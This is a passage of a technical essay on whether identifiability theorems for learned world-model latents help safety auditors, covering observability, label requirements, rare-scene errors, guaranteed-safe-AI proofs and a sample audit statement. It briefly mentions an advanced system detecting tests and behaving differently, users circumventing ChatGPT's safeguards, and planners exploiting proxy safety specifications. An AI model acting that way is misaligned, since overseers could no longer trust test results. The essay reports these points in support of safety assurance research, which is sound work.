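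Suppose a pedestrian stands behind the car in 2% of such scenes. The best prediction a model can make from this image is a probability of 0.02. Its training loss can be as low as possible, and retrained copies will agree on 0.02. If it must answer yes or no, it can be right 98% of the time by always answering no. An auditor who relied on training loss, agreement between copies and accuracy would find no problem.

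### What earlier frames and second sensors add

Earlier frames help if they differ between the two states. If the video shows a pedestrian walking behind the car and not coming out, a model with memory can infer that the pedestrian is still there. If the pedestrian was already hidden when the camera arrived, the earlier frames may also be identical in both states.

Control theory studies this question as observability. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) applies it to world models by considering, for each state, the other states that the observations cannot distinguish from it. For linear systems, Kalman's test shows whether observations over time determine the state. The nonlinear case is less well understood. In practice, the observations must also come early enough to act on. For example, a car may learn that a pedestrian was hidden from view only when the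 pedestrian steps out, too late for the car to brake.

Wang and co-authors prove a simple case in which memory is enough. A point moves around a circle by an angle θ at each step, and the learner observes only its horizontal position y. If w is the hidden vertical position, then

y_{t+1} = cos θ · y_t − sin θ · w_t.

One observation leaves w_t unknown, so it can't determine the next position. Two consecutive observations determine w, and therefore all later positions, unless sin θ = 0. In a noisy simulation with θ = 0.4, the squared error eight steps ahead was 2.27 for a network that used one observation and 0.030 for one that used eight. Sixteen steps ahead, the errors were 0.778 and 0.056. The first network's error fell only because the point had just completed a full turn and was close to where it started.

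Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a similar pattern for the cart and pole. They trained a probe to read the velocities from the latents of two world models, and divided its error by the error with shuffled targets. This ratio was about 130% with one frame, 10% to 11% with three frames, and 1% to 2% when the models also received the true velocities, as if from a second sensor. Better velocity estimates improved the predictions of future latents but did not consistently raise the reward.

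Memory can make predictions correct without determining what the hidden states are. Suppose people disappear behind the car for one frame. Those who entered from the left are visible in the next frame with probability 0.8, and those who entered from the right with probability 0.1. In one model, everybody from the left keeps walking and everybody from the right stops. Walkers reappear with probability 0.8 and people who stopped with probability 0.1. In another model, 8/9 of the people from the left and 1/9 of those from the right keep walking. Walkers reappear with probability 0.9, and people who stopped never do. Both models give the same predictions, since 8/9 × 0.9 = 0.8 and 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1, but they differ on who is walking behind the car.

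A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts on a state it can't observe directly. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) proves that if two hidden states have the same distribution of observations, infinitely many recordings may not determine the model, even when longer sequences of observations distinguish the states. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two such POMDPs that give the same data under random exploration. It notes that either would be good enough for planning if the goals concern observations, but that nobody could reliably set a goal for a particular hidden state.

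A second camera across the street can show the pedestrian directly. The two images together can then determine the state even if neither does alone, but the developer has to give both to one encoder. Multi-view methods that train separate encoders to produce matching outputs recover the factors that the sensors share. Here only one camera registers the pedestrian, so this training would encourage the encoders to discard the information that the second camera adds.

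### How much data is enough?

Most of the theorems assume unlimited data. Klindt and colleagues bound the recovery error in terms of the remaining loss, but they don't show how that loss depends on the number of frames. Nelson and colleagues also leave finite samples to future work.

For nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* credits Lyu and Fu (2022) with the first finite-sample result and derives a sharper one. To reach an MCC of at least 1 − ε with a probability of failure of at most q, the required number of samples is proportional to

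(d + log(1/q)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of factors and Δ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable changes their distribution. Halving the error should therefore take four times as much data. The constant of proportionality depends on the problem and is unknown, so an auditor can't calculate a sufficient sample size from the formula.

The paper's simulations confirmed the predicted effects of d and Δ but not of ε. In theory, the error is proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of samples. The first setup in which more data reduced the error at all had an exponent of −0.0014, so a hundred times more data would reduce the error by less than 1%. The paper attributes this to imperfect optimisation and reports that the theory held in tests under favourable conditions.

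For causal representations, Lee and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated mixing matrix shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. They know of only one earlier bound, by Acartürk and co-workers in 2024, which shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving the error would take sixteen times as much data. Lee and colleagues also guarantee the correct causal graph, but only if the weakest influence exceeds a threshold that falls as the sample grows. With too little data, an arrow may be missing from the estimated graph because the influence is too weak to detect. Both bounds assume linear mixing without noise, and Lee and colleagues call theirs a first step towards the nonlinear case.

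More is known when the hidden state takes a limited number of discrete values and each observation reveals which one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews algorithms for this setting whose data requirements grow only polynomially with the number of states, number of actions, episode length and required precision. The parked car violates the main condition because its image doesn't reveal the state.

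### When the number of factors is unknown

The LeJEPA theorem also assumes that the encoder has as many latents as there are true factors. Klindt and colleagues tested other numbers of latents in simulations with eight factors. With fewer than eight latents, the encoder recovered part of the latent space well and lost the rest. It is not yet known which part an encoder keeps. With more than eight, recovery stopped improving.

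They suggest estimating the number of factors with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_M²),

where M is the number of latents and the λs are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. If twelve latents have eight eigenvalues of 1 and four of 0, the ratio is 8²/8 = 8. In both settings they tested, the ratio equalled M as long as M was no larger than the true number of factors, and was below M after that. An auditor could ask for models with more and more latents and see where the ratio stops keeping up. This is an empirical pattern in simulations, without a theorem behind it. It also counts only factors that vary in the data and affect the images, so a single-frame encoder's ratio could not reveal the pedestrian behind the parked car.

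## What could an auditor conclude from a guarantee that holds?

An auditor who accepts every assumption can conclude that the latents match the true factors, up to the ambiguity the theorem allows. The people who hired the auditor probably want to know something else, such as whether the robot will hit anything. Answering that takes several steps beyond the theorem, and each of them can fail even if the theorem is true.

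### A safety proof about a model's states

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

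They argue that testing can't provide the same assurance because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. For comparison, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The proof holds only relative to the world model, so the model's states must have the meanings used in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 is having no world model, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited. An identifiability theorem might help raise a learned model's level, because experts can only audit variables whose meaning they know.

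The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it cancelled a planned machine-learning strand in November 2025 because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such proofs had become less likely. The programme ends in 2027 and now concentrates on tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Software is easier to start with than a warehouse because a program's variables are already defined and don't have to be recovered from camera images.

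In the robot example, the box is four metres from the robot's camera on average, with a standard deviation of one metre. The safety rule is that the box must never be closer than half a metre to the camera, which is 3.5 standard deviations below the average. A verifier might prove that the controller never breaks this rule in the world model. To apply the proof to the real robot, we need to know how to compute the distance from the learned latents, and how accurate the result is when the box is very close.

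### Giving the latents names

We need labelled examples to learn which latent, or which combination of latents, represents distance, because no identifiability theorem establishes this. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) compares the process to giving someone a knob for each factor and a display of the latents. If turning the distance knob moves only one latent, the person can call that latent "distance".

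Linear identifiability makes this much easier. If the learned latents are ẑ = Az for some invertible matrix A, then the standardised distance is

z₁ = w₁ẑ₁ + … + w_dẑ_d,

where the weights are the first row of A⁻¹. Each labelled scene gives one linear equation for the weights. Without noise, d scenes with linearly independent latents therefore determine the readout everywhere. If the labels are in metres and the average distance is unknown, there is also an offset to find, so d + 1 scenes are needed.

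For example, suppose the latents are the rotated pair ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. In one labelled scene, the light is ordinary and the box is one standard deviation further away than usual, so the latents are (0.71, 0.71). In another, the box is at its usual distance and the room is one standard deviation brighter than usual, so the latents are (0.71, −0.71). The only weights that give distances of 1 and 0 in these scenes are w₁ = w₂ = 0.71. The same weights also give the correct distance for a very close box in a dark room, although neither labelled scene resembles that one.

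Once a method such as DSReg has recovered each factor up to order and sign, one noiseless label can be enough to identify which latent represents a factor and whether its sign is flipped. For example, if the standardised distance is −1.3 and only one latent equals 1.3 or −1.3, that latent represents the distance, and its sign is flipped if it equals 1.3.

Without linear identifiability, a readout can be right on every labelled scene and wrong elsewhere. Take an encoder that rotates each scene's factors by 45 degrees for every standard deviation between that scene and the average one. If all the labelled scenes are one standard deviation from the average, the encoder has rotated them all by 45 degrees, and a linear probe can undo this exactly. Now put the box three standard deviations closer than usual, in ordinary light. The encoder rotates this scene by 135 degrees and outputs (2.12, −2.12),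 from which the probe computes

0.71 × 2.12 + 0.71 × (−2.12) = 0.

The linear probe outputs the usual distance of four metres when the box is one metre away. A nonlinear probe that undid the whole swirl would give the same output as the linear one on every labelled scene, but would also give the correct distance here. More labels at the same distance from the average scene would not distinguish the two probes.

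### How many labels in practice?

Real labels are noisy, and the learner may not know which latent goes with which concept. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, study the case in which each concept is a function of one latent. They regress each concept on all the latents, with a penalty that favours using few of them. The number of labels that guarantees accuracy E in the regression weights is

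n ≥ 64c²σ² · (p + √(8p · log(d/q)) + 8 log(d/q)) / E².

Here σ is the noise in the labels, d is the number of latents, q is the permitted probability of failure, and p is the number of terms used to describe the shape of each function. The value of c depends on how strongly the latents correlate.

Suppose there are ten latents, each proportional to its concept with a weight of one, and the label noise is a tenth of a standard deviation. If no two latents have a correlation above 0.036 and we accept a 5% risk of any mismatch, the formula gives about 2,500 labels. With 1,000 latents it gives about 4,500. The number of latents has little effect on the number of labels because it appears only inside a logarithm.

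In experiments, matching often took far fewer labels, even when the latents were more correlated than the theorem allows. On simulated data with ten factors, 20 labels were enough to match essentially every latent from the mechanism-sparsity method of Lachapelle and colleagues. The resulting readouts had an average R² of 0.72, which rose to 0.77 with 10,000 labels. Latents from an iVAE trained on the same data needed about 10,000 labels for reliable matching, and R² was still only 0.28. Labels can determine the order and scale of the latents but can't fix latents that still mix the factors, so a developer can name every latent correctly and still read the values badly.

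### A rule about one object

In the DSReg paper, Zheng and colleagues describe a household robot that must slide a cup left without moving the knife beside it. The planning theorem of Klindt and colleagues doesn't cover this task, because it only applies to costs that stay the same when the latents are rotated. A rule about the knife depends on one particular direction in the latent space, and so does the rule about the distance to the box.

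A labelled readout solves this problem. The rule becomes w₁ẑ₁ + … + w_dẑ_d ≥ −3.5, which a verifier can check in the rotated space without knowing the rotation. But the proof now depends on the weights. If noisy labels leave the estimated direction five degrees off, the readout includes 0.087 times the brightness. In a room three standard deviations brighter than usual, this makes the box appear 26 centimetres further away than it is, about half the distance the rule is meant to preserve. The verifier therefore has to prove a stricter rule, with a margin that covers the readout error.

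### Rare scenes

In the earlier example with two factors, nearly optimal training guaranteed an average squared error of at most 0.067, or 0.0667 before we round further. Scenes with a combined probability of 0.0001 hardly affect this average. If all the error fell on them, their mean squared error could be as large as

0.0667 / 0.0001 = 667,

which corresponds to an error of about 26 standard deviations. The bound isn't tight for common scenes either, since it allows an error of more than half a standard deviation in up to 27% of all scenes.

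An auditor would notice latents 26 standard deviations from their mean. A more worrying encoder is exact unless the box is closer than half a metre, in which case it outputs the usual four metres. Such scenes have a probability of about 0.00023, and the average squared error is only 0.0033. The encoder also meets the conditions for the 0.067 bound. Its alignment loss is less than 0.006 above the optimum (the example allowed 0.01), and its covariance matrix differs from the identity by about 0.003 (the example allowed 0.05). The guarantee therefore holds for an encoder that misses every violation of the safety rule.

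A random test set probably wouldn't reveal the fault. Among 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, there is only a 21% chance that even one has the box inside the limit. The auditor can instead create such scenes by placing the box within half a metre, at random positions and under random lighting. If the readout detects it in all 3,000 of 3,000 scenes, the auditor can be 95% confident, without relying on any identifiability theorem, that the readout misses fewer than 0.1% of such scenes.

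### Conditions that differ from training

The 0.067 is an average over the training distribution. In a more crowded warehouse, boxes might come within half a metre 100 times as often, in 2.3% of scenes. The same faulty encoder would then miss a box in one scene out of 43.

The exact version of the theorem also covers scenes that almost never occur in training. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region, so if a continuous encoder is exactly optimal, its latents equal Qz even in those scenes. Real training does not reach an exact optimum. Even an exact result would no longer apply if the lens were scratched, since that changes the mixing function, or if people entered a room that had only contained boxes.

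A planner can also make rare errors common. If it searches thousands of plans for the fastest one that the model classifies as safe, it may favour plans whose danger the readout fails to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications. A measurable substitute for harm may track it well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

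Errors accumulate over time as well. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a safety proof covering n steps implies that the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is 37%. A robot that takes ten steps a second takes 10,000 in about 17 minutes. An identifiability theorem doesn't supply ε, because we can't infer how often the model is wrong about the rule from a small average error in the latents.

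Ammann lists run-time monitoring among the programme's aims. This is software that compares incoming observations with the model and flags anomalies. It could catch the faulty encoder, because the reported distance would jump from half a metre to four metres between two frames. It would be less useful if the box was already too close when the camera was switched on.

### Concepts that are not factors

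Distance is a convenient example because it is one of the true factors, but many safety rules use concepts that are not true factors. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that an AI system should never cause harm, and point out that people disagree about whether some cases count as harm.

Marconato and colleagues argue that human concepts can differ arbitrarily from the factors that generate the data. Biological processes in an apple tree make an apple look ripe, but most people don't know about these processes and just call the apple red. A model that recovered all of these processes would still have no latent for "red". Which concepts are useful also depends on the person using them, since a doctor can work with terms that mean nothing to a patient.

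People may be unable to interpret a latent even when it corresponds to a single factor. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require the latent to steadily rise or fall as the factor increases. A latent that encoded a box's possible distances in an arbitrary order would depend on distance alone, but nobody could tell from a small change in it whether the box had moved closer. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that identifiability is an important prerequisite for reliable estimation but isn't sufficient for interpretability.

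Some concepts are functions of several factors. If the harm done in a collision were proportional to momentum (mass times velocity), it would be a quadratic function of linearly recovered latents. A general quadratic function of d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. With ten latents, a readout would need 66 noiseless labels, compared with 11 for a linear function. With 100 latents, it would need 5,151 instead of 101. If nobody knows the form of the function, no finite number of labels determines it everywhere. If harm also depends on something the latents leave out, such as whether the person has brittle bones, no function of the latents can be correct.

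One response is to aim to recover only a chosen set of concepts, as *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) does. Each concept is a linear function of the latents. "Small dark red object", for example, combines two one-dimensional concepts, colour and size. The number of environments needed grows with the dimension of the concepts rather than with the total number of latents, which may be much larger. The task-relevant blocks in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* are similar, and Zheng and colleagues give the example of a car whose planner needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their colours. Neither approach helps with a concept that has no agreed definition.

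Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in formal logic that refer to concepts neural networks have learned to recognise. A verifier could then prove that the system never enters a state the network classifies as harmful, but the system could still enter a harmful state that the network misclassifies. They also suggest specifying safety for the whole system where possible. For a self-driving car, engineers can require a minimum distance from other road users without defining what it means for the vision component to recognise a pedestrian correctly. The auditor can then check the distance with a separate instrument and may not have to interpret the latents.

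### Does the auditor need identifiability?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many failures in interpretability research to a lack of identifiability, meaning that researchers' data don't determine a unique explanation. Two incompatible explanations of a network can have equally high scores. On this view, an auditor who inspects latents without a uniqueness result may give them a meaning that an equally good model would contradict.

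*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a guarantee is useful even when a method works in practice, because evidence from past cases may not generalise, and an identifiability result at least specifies which assumption to check.

Success with labelled readouts doesn't fully answer this objection. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed even on an unstructured representation, so high accuracy may come from the probe rather than the representation. Latents trained with labels for one concept can also encode information about another. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model learned the shape and size of a sprite from labelled images with the sprite always in the centre. When the sprite later moved, the latents for shape and size also carried information about its position.

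These are strong objections to claims about what a representation means, but an auditor often needs only a weaker claim. An alarm that detects every box within half a metre is useful even if the representation is badly organised and detection depends mostly on a flexible probe. Tests on new labelled scenes can bound the alarm's error rate under the tested conditions, whatever the latents mean. This fits Kori and Russo's proposal to match the guarantee to the model's purpose.

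Tests cover only the conditions in which they are run. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. If each mile carries the same risk, this supports a failure rate below three per million miles with 95% confidence. But other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate the estimate. An advanced system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An identifiability theorem wouldn't prevent this, because it concerns the encoder and not what the controller does with the latents.

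For one robot in one room, staged tests and a labelled readout seem to give an auditor most of what they need, and the theorem adds little. It would add more in situations that nobody can stage or label, but only the exact version would help there, because the approximate version also holds for an encoder that misses every dangerous scene. In practice, the theorem mainly helps the auditor use fewer labels and know which assumptions to examine.

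### A statement an auditor could sign

For the robot and the box, the auditor's statement might read as follows, with invented test results.

> We examined one version of the encoder, the distance readout, the world model and the controller, and our findings apply to the test room and the camera that made the training recordings. The code that moved the box and set the lamp during recording drew both from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes. We looked for different arrangements of the box and lamp that gave the same image and found none, but we cannot exclude other factors that stayed constant throughout the recordings. If there are no such factors and every arrangement gives a different image, the latents match distance and brightness up to a rotation or reflection, with a squared error of at most 0.067 on average over scenes like those in the recordings. The error in any particular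 scene could be larger. The developer fitted the distance readout to 200 labelled scenes. We then tested it in 3,000 new scenes with random positions and lighting, all with the box less than half a metre from the camera, and it was below 0.6 metres every time. We are 95% confident that it would be 0.6 metres or more in fewer than 0.1% of such scenes. The verifier proved that the controller keeps the readout above 0.6 metres in the world model. We compared the model's predictions with the real box only for pushes of the strengths in the recordings, and we draw no conclusion about stronger pushes. We do not conclude that the robot is safe around people or that it cannot cause harm. Our findings no longer apply if anyone changes the software, the camera, the room or the objects in it.
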